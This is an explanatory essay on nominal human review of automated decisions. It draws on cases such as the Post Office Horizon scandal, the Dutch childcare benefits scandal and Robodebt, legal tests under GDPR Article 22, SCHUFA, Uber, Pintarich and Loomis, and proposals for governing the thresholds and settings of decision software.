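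The companies earn a share of the spending that their reviews prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. With a hypothetical 10% share, a company would earn $1,000 for stopping a $10,000 operation and nothing for approving it. The clinician who signs may receive none of this money, but the clinician's employer does. The employer also decides how many files the clinician receives each day, what the screen shows first and how much explanation an approval requires.

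The government says that the adjustments for quality, its own audits and patients' unchanged right to appeal will restrain the companies. These safeguards would work best against denials that somebody contests, and would do less when a doctor stops submitting requests because each one takes too long. Judging the pilot will therefore require data on patients whose doctors never submitted a request, as well as the usual counts of approvals and savings.

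### The accounts that sub-postmasters had to sign

In the British Post Office scandal, sub-postmasters both answered for a computer system's output and paid for the shortfalls it showed. Sub-postmasters are self-employed contractors who run local post offices. From 1999 the Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Their standard contract held them responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they cover any shortfall Horizon showed.

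At the end of each accounting period, a sub-postmaster had to declare the branch's accounts before starting the next one. If Horizon showed a £3,000 shortfall, the screen let the sub-postmaster pay the money or settle the debt centrally with the Post Office. From 2005 the screen had no option to dispute the figure, so a sub-postmaster who thought it was wrong had to call a helpline. Some sub-postmasters declared that the accounts balanced so that they could open the next morning, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting.

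Subpostmasters using the Post Office's Horizon accounting system could see the transactions in their own branch, but not Fujitsu's records of known faults. They also couldn't see that Fujitsu's engineers were able to change branch data remotely. The Post Office, which could compare thousands of branches, insisted for years that the system was robust. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of those cases.

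In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon system could cause shortfalls and had done so, and that the original version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The Post Office and Fujitsu have apologised.

Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report, on the harm to victims and their compensation, in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors, while the organisation kept up the fiction that its data was always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them.

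The sub-postmasters' case is the closest real match for a moral crumple zone. They had almost no control over the system but took nearly all the blame for its faults, for up to twenty years. Their situation was worse than Mr Holm's in one respect, because he could have overridden the refusal with a supervisor's help.

Many sub-postmasters noticed that the figures were wrong and said so, but individual vigilance wasn't enough. Each could describe only their own branch, and the only organisations that could see the pattern across branches had a reason not to look for it. Many sub-postmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems.

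### Reviewers who didn't know why they had the file

Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had more power than the sub-postmasters. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning risk model to score applications for childcare benefit, a separate scheme from the child benefit that computers mostly settle. Staff manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but according to Amnesty International's 2021 report, they received no explanation of why the model had scored an application as risky.

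A reviewer who isn't told why the model flagged an application can't confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Suppose the model flagged it because the parent's reported hours changed sharply. An official who knows this can ask about the hours and close the file. If the official knows only that the parent is "high risk", they have to check everything and may mistake the first missing receipt for the reason the application was flagged.

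One of the model's factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The reviewers couldn't have corrected for it because they didn't see the factors.

The model was only one cause of the disaster. The administration read the law as requiring parents to return the entire benefit if they had made certain small mistakes or couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. For many families that came to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court supported this reading until October 2019. Many victims had also come under suspicion through a separate team that investigated whole childcare agencies without using the model. Nobody can say how many families would have escaped without the model, but a milder repayment rule would have protected people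 however the administration had found them.

The administration first treated the parents as fraudsters. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee described their treatment as an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, the tax administration, parliament and the administrative courts. The officials who had reviewed the files were never the main target of criticism. The government apologised and resigned in January 2021.

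In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described its software as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. No court or public inquiry has tested either account. If the officers are right, checking a person's sex could not have caught most of the errors, because a man the system had wrongly marked would still pass.

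### Robodebt: no reviewer to blame

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed most of the human review rather than keeping it as a formality. From 2015 the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

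Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and correctly claims unemployment benefit for the second half. Her annual income is A$26,000. The system counts this as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and sends her a demand to repay some of her benefit.

Officials had used averaging before, but usually after investigating the discrepancy, for instance by contacting the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips themselves. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, more than caseworkers could have handled manually.

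The government defended the scheme as a fair way to recover public money. In November 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it later agreed to repay hundreds of millions of dollars. Catherine Holmes, who led a royal commission into the scheme, concluded in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal". She strongly criticised ministers and senior officials, some of whom had known of legal advice against it.

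Robodebt is good evidence for the value of real review, because a caseworker with an hour and a telephone would have caught the woman's case at once. It is poor evidence for nominal review, since a caseworker with two minutes and no payslips would have signed the same letters. The department could then have told journalists that a trained official had checked each debt.

### Who took the blame, and which cases get investigated

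| Case | Who formally answered for the decision | Who set the system | Who got the blame first | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | NaviHealth's doctors | NaviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth from 2020 | The companies | No trial yet |
| Cigna | Medical directors | Cigna | Cigna and a named doctor | Lawsuits and official inquiries |
| Post Office | Sub-postmasters | Post Office and Fujitsu | Sub-postmasters | Courts cleared them and faulted Horizon |
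| Dutch childcare benefit | Tax officials | Tax administration | Parents | The government resigned |
| Robodebt | The department | Ministers and senior officials | Welfare recipients | A royal commission criticised those who set it up |

The experiments on blame asked people to choose between someone who delegates a decision and someone who carries it out. In two of these five cases, the authorities instead first accused the person the decision was about, as if Ms Vega had received a letter calling her a cheat. Only the sub-postmasters were clearly a moral crumple zone, and they were also the ones who owed the money.

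In the three cases that have reached official findings, responsibility eventually shifted towards the people who controlled the system. That is a weak reason for optimism, because a case in which the sub-postmaster or parent was still blamed would look like an ordinary theft or overpayment, and nobody would have set up an inquiry into it.

The same selection makes it hard to learn what causes failures. Suppose 1,000 agencies use scoring tools, and 20 fail badly enough to attract an inquiry. If all 20 had hurried reviewers, but so did 900 of the other 980, hurry alone can't explain the failures. Investigators who saw only the 20 could easily conclude that it did. They would have to visit some of the other 980 to find out, and neither courts nor newspapers have much reason to do that.

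Errors in a person's favour are even less likely to be discovered. Before insurers began using forecasts, some nursing homes kept patients longer than necessary because insurers paid by the day. Even critics of UnitedHealth whom Ross and Herman interviewed accept that traditional Medicare still wastes money. A coordinator who approves an unneeded week may expose a frail patient to an infection, but the family is unlikely to sue, and the insurer will probably record the week as needed care.

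## How the law tests whether a human decided

Suppose a law restricts decisions that a machine makes without a person. Headquarters could comply by giving its caseworkers enough time to judge each claim. It could also leave the software as it is and have Mr Holm sign the refusals. At two minutes a file, signing 10,000 refusals would take him about 330 hours, roughly a fifth of a working year. If his signature takes the agency outside the law, the agency can avoid the restriction with little staff time.

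Under such a law, Ms Vega could be worse off with a nominal reviewer than with none. She may have a right to ask for a person to review her claim if a machine openly refuses it, but if the refusal carries Mr Holm's name, the agency can reply that a person already has. Courts and legislatures have therefore had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

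The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing doesn't have to involve AI, so a points table counts.

The rule has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health information. Ms Vega's score includes points for her type of illness, so the agency would need either her explicit consent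 or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

If "solely" means that no person took part, Mr Holm's signature removes all these protections. But the EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The EDPS states in its paper that it is not interpreting the law, and a court couldn't enforce the presumption.

### When the score is the decision

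In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) found another way to look beyond a human signature. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

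OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, which sided with SCHUFA. She then went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

The CJEU said it could if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Its reasoning had three steps, one for each condition in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
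2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The decision must affect the person significantly. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score did.

The second step matters most for nominal review. Because the court treated the score itself as a decision, it did not have to consider what the bank's employees did before they signed, as it would have if it had treated the bank's refusal as the only decision.

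The court also warned that a narrower reading of Article 22, under which only the bank made the decision, would leave a gap in protection and let companies circumvent the article. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind them. Under the narrower reading, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information, and the bank generally couldn't supply it because it didn't have it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so OQ didn't have to invoke it first.

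The judgment left several questions open. The court didn't set a figure for "strongly", and as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the ruling as covering banks whose employees take part but follow the scores in almost all cases. That seems right for employees who add nothing, but it is less clear for a bank where someone studies every file for an hour and ends up agreeing with an accurate score, because the CJEU case didn't involve such a bank.

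The court also did not decide whether German law provides a valid exception for credit scoring. According to Michalsons, a law firm, that question went back to the judges in Wiesbaden. They had already expressed serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of a score and not its calculation.

The argument about a gap in protection is weaker in Ms Vega's case than in OQ's. The CJEU stressed that OQ's case involved three parties, with one company holding the information and another issuing the refusal. In the benefits office, headquarters both runs the tool and employs Mr Holm, so it can't say that somebody else has the information. The broad meaning of "decision" could still cover Ms Vega's score.

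In February 2025 the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach her result. It said a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

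In Ms Vega's case, a good explanation would be that without the points for recent work, her score would have been 37 instead of 62. She would then know that she lost the allowance because of the trial week. Under the literal reading of "solely", she would have no right to that explanation because Mr Holm signed the decision.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automation could become normal in employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality.

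The member states' governments were more cautious. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their first compromise appeared to drop the change to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the draft then under discussion kept a prohibition with limited exceptions. But the draft relaxed the exception for contracts by letting a company call an automated decision "necessary" even if a person could have made it.

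The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording.

The change to the contract exception could reduce the demand for nominal reviewers, because a company that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to pay someone to sign. It would still have to provide a person to review a decision on request. If it refuses 10,000 people a year and 5% of them ask for a review, the 330 hours once spread over every file at two minutes each would allow 40 minutes for each of the 500 requests. Those 500 people would probably get a better review than before, but the other 9,500 would get none,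 and some of them wouldn't know they could ask.

### Uber had to prove that its reviewers could say no

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and the drivers argued that these decisions were automated. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff were sufficiently involved. Uber said that a specialist team investigated such cases and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver.

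The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber hadn't heard the drivers and hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A second signature therefore didn't help, because adding a reviewer doesn't make up for missing information.

It mattered a great deal that Uber had to prove the review was more than nominal. A driver can't see what was on the reviewer's screen or how often a manager rejected an override. Uber could have produced instructions, case notes and examples of reviewers who cleared a driver that the software had flagged. If it had no such records, it lost. If the drivers had been required to prove that the review was nominal, they might well have lost on the same facts.

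The court found that Uber had failed to show meaningful human intervention in three cases. Its ruling doesn't establish that the drivers were innocent of fraud, or that Uber's reviewers never overruled the software.

Turki also describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Omnibus proposals to this case and three others. They argue that the proposals would have strengthened Uber's position, because it could have claimed that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. The proposals could also let a company resist a worker's request for data if the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. In a related case, drivers had used such requests to learn how Uber's systems affected their work. Without this data, workers may be unable to find out what a human reviewer did, which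 would make a right to meaningful review less useful to them.

### An agency that denied making a decision

Uber argued that people had decided, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Australian tax office benefited from the argument that no person had decided.

Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax official entered some details into a program that generated a letter from a template, and did not check the letter before it went out. According to the letter, he could settle his debt by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date, and that sum included the interest. He paid, but the tax office then said that he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

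Two of the three judges on the Full Federal Court agreed. They held that a decision normally requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but the official hadn't reached the conclusion in it, so it didn't bind the tax office. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, and that an agency shouldn't be able to disown what its own systems had sent someone.

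The majority's concern was reasonable, since a clerical error shouldn't automatically cost the public hundreds of thousands of dollars. But under their test, someone who receives a fully automated refusal may have no decision to challenge in court, because no official reached a conclusion. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer program's output as the decision of a named office-holder. That gives the citizen someone to sue, but it also makes the office-holder formally responsible for a decision they don't control in practice.

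The test does little to expose nominal review, because Mr Holm has gone through a mental process even if he only glances at the ticked box and thinks "fine". The test might expose someone who approves fifty claims with one click, because that person hasn't reached a conclusion about any one of them.

### Scores that only advise

American courts have considered tools that advise a judge, who then announces the decision in open court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. A report prepared for sentencing gave him a high risk score, and the judge mentioned it when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept the program's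 weights secret.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It ruled that judges could consider a COMPAS score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and that they had to explain what other factors independently supported the sentence. Reports that included a score also had to carry written warnings, for example that the method was secret and that the score came from data about groups. The sentencing judge had said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS.

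Perhaps he would have, but nobody could check. The natural experiment in Kentucky, where a recommendation made judges more lenient in marginal cases, shows that a judge's own account isn't enough, because in such cases a judge can give good reasons for either result. Each judge could therefore have passed the *Loomis* test in every case, even though the recommendation changed a large share of the decisions. The test can identify a judge who has no reason except the score, but not one whose choice between good reasons depends on the score.

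The written warnings seem unlikely to solve this. Gaudeul and colleagues told professionals that an AI might lead them to discriminate, but its advice still affected whom they chose. A warning also gives a judge nothing to use in place of a score that might be wrong.

### Statutes that describe the reviewer

The EU's AI Act sets out in more detail what a reviewer needs. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need.

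These duties don't apply yet. Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage* reports that the AI part of the Omnibus, which is already in force, moved the high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. The first date applies to uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act might not cover Ms Vega's points table, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. The table is probably not covered if headquarters itself chose the 25 points for recent work, but probably is if a program learned that number from past claims, even though Mr Holm has two minutes in either case.

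Articles 14 and 26 also concern what reviewers are able to do, but include no check on whether they do it. Chiodo and colleagues argue that Articles 14 and 22 only partly account for the different ways to involve a person. They describe someone who can only stop a system as trivially monitoring it, although Article 14 lists stopping the output among the reviewer's powers.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Applying this test means considering, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Act allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, including a human review on request, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data. A British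 agency would therefore gain less than an EU one by pretending that someone had reviewed an ordinary case, but might still gain a lot in a case like Ms Vega's, which involves health data.

The UK data regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, explains "meaningful" in more detail. Under it, reviewers should have real influence on the decision and the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation against all the available information instead of applying it routinely.

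Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in September 2026. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the committee said that the mere presence of a person isn't enough, and that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

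The committee's standard would be hard to meet in Mr Holm's office, where he sees the ticked box before he reads the file. Headquarters could hide the recommendation until he records a provisional answer, but the committee's report only advises the government and doesn't require any agency to do this.

Crick also cites Ben Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green concluded that such policies often expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and may give false reassurance about flawed tools. This is a serious objection to any test that considers only the reviewer's qualifications, but a weaker one to a rule about what the reviewer must read, because an organisation can comply with that rule even if people are poor at spotting a machine's errors.

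Since January 2025, California law has let health insurers deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or other competent health professional makes the decision. That person must review and consider the recommendation of the patient's doctor, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't have done this, even if the denial is right. The rule applies only when the insurer denies, delays or reduces care, so software can still approve a request.

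In September 2026 California also adopted a law against firing workers based on AI alone. How much such a rule protects workers depends on what counts as "alone", the same difficulty that "solely" raises in Article 22. A bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 tried to address this. It would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as the worker's personnel file, when an employer relied primarily on a tool's output to dismiss someone.

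### What each test examines

| Test | Presence of a person | Information | Time | Authority | Actual influence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| SCHUFA | No | No | No | No | Yes, the score's influence |
| Amsterdam court on Uber | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | No, only whether reviewers could change the outcome |
| *Pintarich* | Yes, and a mental process | No | No | No | No |
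| *Loomis* | Yes | Warnings about the score | No | Assumed | Yes, but by the judge's own account |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Only as part of "support" | Yes | No |
| UK Act with the regulator's guidance | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes |
| California medical denials | Yes | Yes, and the reviewer must use it | Only by implication | Assumed | No |

None of these tests sets a minimum review time, although a lack of time was the clearest sign of nominal review in the press investigations. A fixed minimum would be crude, because a file can take anywhere from a minute to a day. But a court could ask whether anyone could have read the required material in the time recorded.

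### A reviewer who approves 99%

Suppose Mr Holm receives 1,000 recommendations and approves 990. That 99% approval rate alone doesn't show whether his conduct resembles the banks' in SCHUFA, because the CJEU relied on how often a poor score led to a refusal, not on how often the bank and the score agreed.

| Recommendations | Refusals he reverses | Grants he reverses | Overall agreement | Recommended refusals that stand |
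|---|---|---|---|---|
| 980 grants, 20 refusals | 10 | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 600 grants, 400 refusals | 10 | 0 | 99% | 97.5% |
| 600 grants, 400 refusals | 0 | 10 | 99% | 100% |

In the first row, a recommendation to refuse is no more decisive than a coin toss. In the third row, it is always decisive, and Mr Holm's review changed the outcome only for the ten people he refused against the tool's advice.

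Suppose that in the second row he has two minutes per file, no doctor's letter and a supervisor who approves only the most obvious overrides. On a literal reading of Article 22, his signature makes all 1,000 decisions human. They would probably also pass under *Pintarich*, because he forms some conclusion about each file. Under *Loomis* he would have to give reasons that support the refusal independently of the score. The agency's standard paragraph shouldn't be enough, but software could easily write him a more specific one.

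The agency would probably lose in Amsterdam, where it would have to show that the official who signs its refusals had the information and authority to change the outcome. A British court that followed the regulator's guidance should reach the same result. If California's medical rule applied to benefit claims, all his refusals would break it, since he never sees the clinical history. The agency might also be in breach of Article 26 of the AI Act for giving him too little authority or support, but that breach wouldn't by itself get Ms Vega her allowance.

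Now suppose he has an hour for each file, the doctor's letter and a cooperative supervisor, and that the ten recommendations he reverses are the only wrong ones. He passes every test that looks at his working conditions. Under SCHUFA, however, a court could still treat the score as the decision, even though he checked every file and corrected every error. The reason is that 97.5% of recommended refusals still stand, which is close to "almost all cases".

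Under SCHUFA, the agency could still use the tool, but it would need a law that authorised the scoring and provided safeguards, and it would have to explain the score to claimants. Those requirements are reasonable even if the agency has done everything right and the tool is right 99% of the time, because Ms Vega could be in the other 1%.

An official who has everything he needs but doesn't use it can pass the tests based on working conditions, and one who agrees with a good tool after careful thought can fail the test based on outcomes. Results from planted errors would help a court tell these officials apart, but none of these laws expressly requires an agency to collect such results.

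### Who has to change something after losing

The SCHUFA ruling reaches furthest beyond the reviewer. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that it extends Article 22 to companies that produce a score for someone else to use. But SCHUFA itself produced a prediction, and the banks used it to refuse loans. If a court applied the ruling to the supplier of Ms Vega's tool, the supplier would have to justify the 20, 25 and 17 points, but it could truthfully say that headquarters chose the threshold of 60.

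Under the AI Act, the supplier must build a system that people can oversee, and the agency must choose and support the people who oversee it. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to check whether the statute on allowances justifies a threshold of 60. California's medical law regulates the settings somewhat more closely. It bars insurers from using tools that rely solely on data about groups of patients, and it lets state regulators inspect the tools.

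The Amsterdam ruling held Uber, which configured the software, responsible for how it organised its reviews. Only Uber could have given its reviewers more information, but a company can fix that fault without changing the software that flags drivers. *Pintarich* and *Loomis* dealt only with the official's part in the decision. The court in *Pintarich* asked what was in a tax officer's mind, and the court in *Loomis* left the weights of COMPAS secret while requiring the judge to give better reasons.

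Oversight can also be nominal at headquarters, where tests aimed at the reviewer would not detect it. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

If Ms Vega sued under the Amsterdam test and won, the agency could respond by giving Mr Holm an hour for each file and changing nothing else. He would phone her, hear about the trial week and override the refusal. The next claimant with a score of 62 and no trial week to explain it would still get a recommendation to refuse, and nobody at headquarters would have had to defend the threshold.

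## Proposals for governing the settings

Most rules about automated decisions still concern the person who reviews them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in US government, from the White House's AI framework to new state laws. Lawmakers don't agree on what human review means. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* lists bills that forbid businesses from "solely relying" on AI, require a human "final" decision-maker, or call for "oversight", "meaningful review" or "affirmative review".

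### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and papers on particular tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects to all of them on two grounds.

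He argues that people can't do what these policies expect. Agencies usually buy a tool because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the real rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it, and explaining a tool's output can make people trust it more even when the output is wrong.

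Green also argues that requiring a reviewer makes a bad tool look acceptable and shifts the blame to the reviewer. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief and all three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks an agency that needs its staff to override a tool constantly should fix the tool or stop using it.

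Green would make the agency justify the tool before using it. The agency would have to show that the tool doesn't cross a "red line" such as predictive policing, that it is accurate and open to inspection, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people will work with the tool, the agency would also need experiments showing that they make better decisions with it than without it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

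Under this scheme, headquarters would have had to test its points table on caseworkers before Ms Vega applied. "Substantially limits" calls for judgement, so the default would have been to leave the decision to people. A test in which some caseworkers also telephoned the claimants might have revealed that there was no field for failed attempts to work.

Much of Green's evidence concerns people who second-guess a prediction, often with no more information than the tool has. It is weaker evidence about an official who can telephone the claimant, and Green himself cites the call screeners in Allegheny County as an exception.

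A reviewer may also serve purposes other than catching errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) asks when oversight works rather than whether it does, and looks for the answer in the system's design, the individual reviewer and the working environment. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that current policy rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. These replies narrow Green's first objection but do little against his second, because even a good reviewer can make an unjust tool easier to defend.

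The weak point in Green's proposal is timing. A council approves a tool once, but ICE's tool went through 19 versions. Green would have agencies keep monitoring how staff use a tool, which isn't the same as requiring approval for each edit.

### Treating a setting as a rule

US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them before the rule binds anyone. Talbert would apply this procedure to a change in software if three conditions hold:

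1. Officials must use the system for decisions that affect benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. The system's design limits the lines of reasoning that the law would otherwise allow.
3. That design shapes the official record that judges later review.

His examples are the removal of "release" at ICE and the eCAT update. Agencies would have to disclose which steps the software forces, in what order, and what it puts in the record, but they wouldn't have to publish source code.

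This would make the agency's leaders answerable, first to anyone who comments and then to the courts, which often check whether an agency responded to the comments. The main drawback is delay, which would slow good changes as well as bad ones. If headquarters wanted to add the question "Did illness end this job?", claimants like Ms Vega might wait months for it. An exception for urgent corrections would help, though agencies would be tempted to describe every change as one.

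An agency could also call the software optional while its managers expect everyone to use it, or divide one large change into a dozen small ones. US law exempts rules of agency organisation and procedure, so the agency's lawyers could also argue that the change falls under that exemption.

Hausman's study of ICE supports the premise that a setting can have the same effect as a policy. It doesn't show that public comments would have changed anything. If comments had been required, the administration might still have removed "release", but it would have had to give its reasons in public, and a court could have examined them.

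### A log of changes and a record of objections

A public log of changes would be much cheaper. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) lists what an organisation should be able to trace about any change to its software: why it was needed, who authorised it, what it altered, how it was checked, what happened once it was running, and who accepted the remaining risk. The paper's example is an order system that splits "cancelled" into "cancelled" and "expired". A programmer sees one new value in a list, but the change may affect refunds, sales statistics and customers whose payment arrives late. Wang and Liu haven't yet tested their proposed framework.

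The best argument for such logs comes from ICE's tool, where researchers had to sue to see edits they could have looked up in a log.

Vague entries such as "Routine recalibration, version 4.2" can easily make a log useless, however, even when they are true. To prevent this, the agency could run last month's claims through the old and new settings and publish how many recommendations changed. This would also answer the objection that openness helps cheats, because the agency would not have to publish the points. Even a good log makes somebody answerable only if a journalist, auditor or legislator reads it.

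A log of settings also leaves out the argument before a change. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record of who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo it, and what happened afterwards. The paper is mainly about companies that develop the most advanced AI, but it proposes the same record for hospitals, banks and ministries.

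The organisation writes most of the record before it acts. The public sees only a summary, and an independent supervisor keeps the names of the people who objected, so that a junior employee can object safely. But the record names anyone in charge who overrides a warning. Some senior officials knew of legal advice against the Robodebt scheme, and such a record could have shown who set that advice aside, and when, without a royal commission.

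It takes some staff time and probably makes managers more cautious. Managers could evade it by choosing a friendly challenger or writing down the objection after they have decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that if the record can have no consequences, "the name is decoration". They support their design with fifty older mechanisms, such as the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota line stop the factory, and theories of governance. They concede that none of those theories shows that their measures will work.

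For AI agents, they add a register in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Expiry dates would suit thresholds too. If the threshold of 60 in Ms Vega's case lapsed every two years unless somebody renewed it, headquarters couldn't keep the supplier's standard setting just because nobody had thought about it.

### A named owner for each threshold and default

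British finance has a working model for assigning responsibility to individuals. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it has to show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

A benefits agency could use the same method for its settings by publishing a list that names the person who answers for the threshold, the points, the ticked box and the required fields. Ms Vega's lawyer and a legislative committee would then know whom to question. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* adds that agencies need designated officials with the power to suspend a system, since a person who can only explain a threshold has little control over it.

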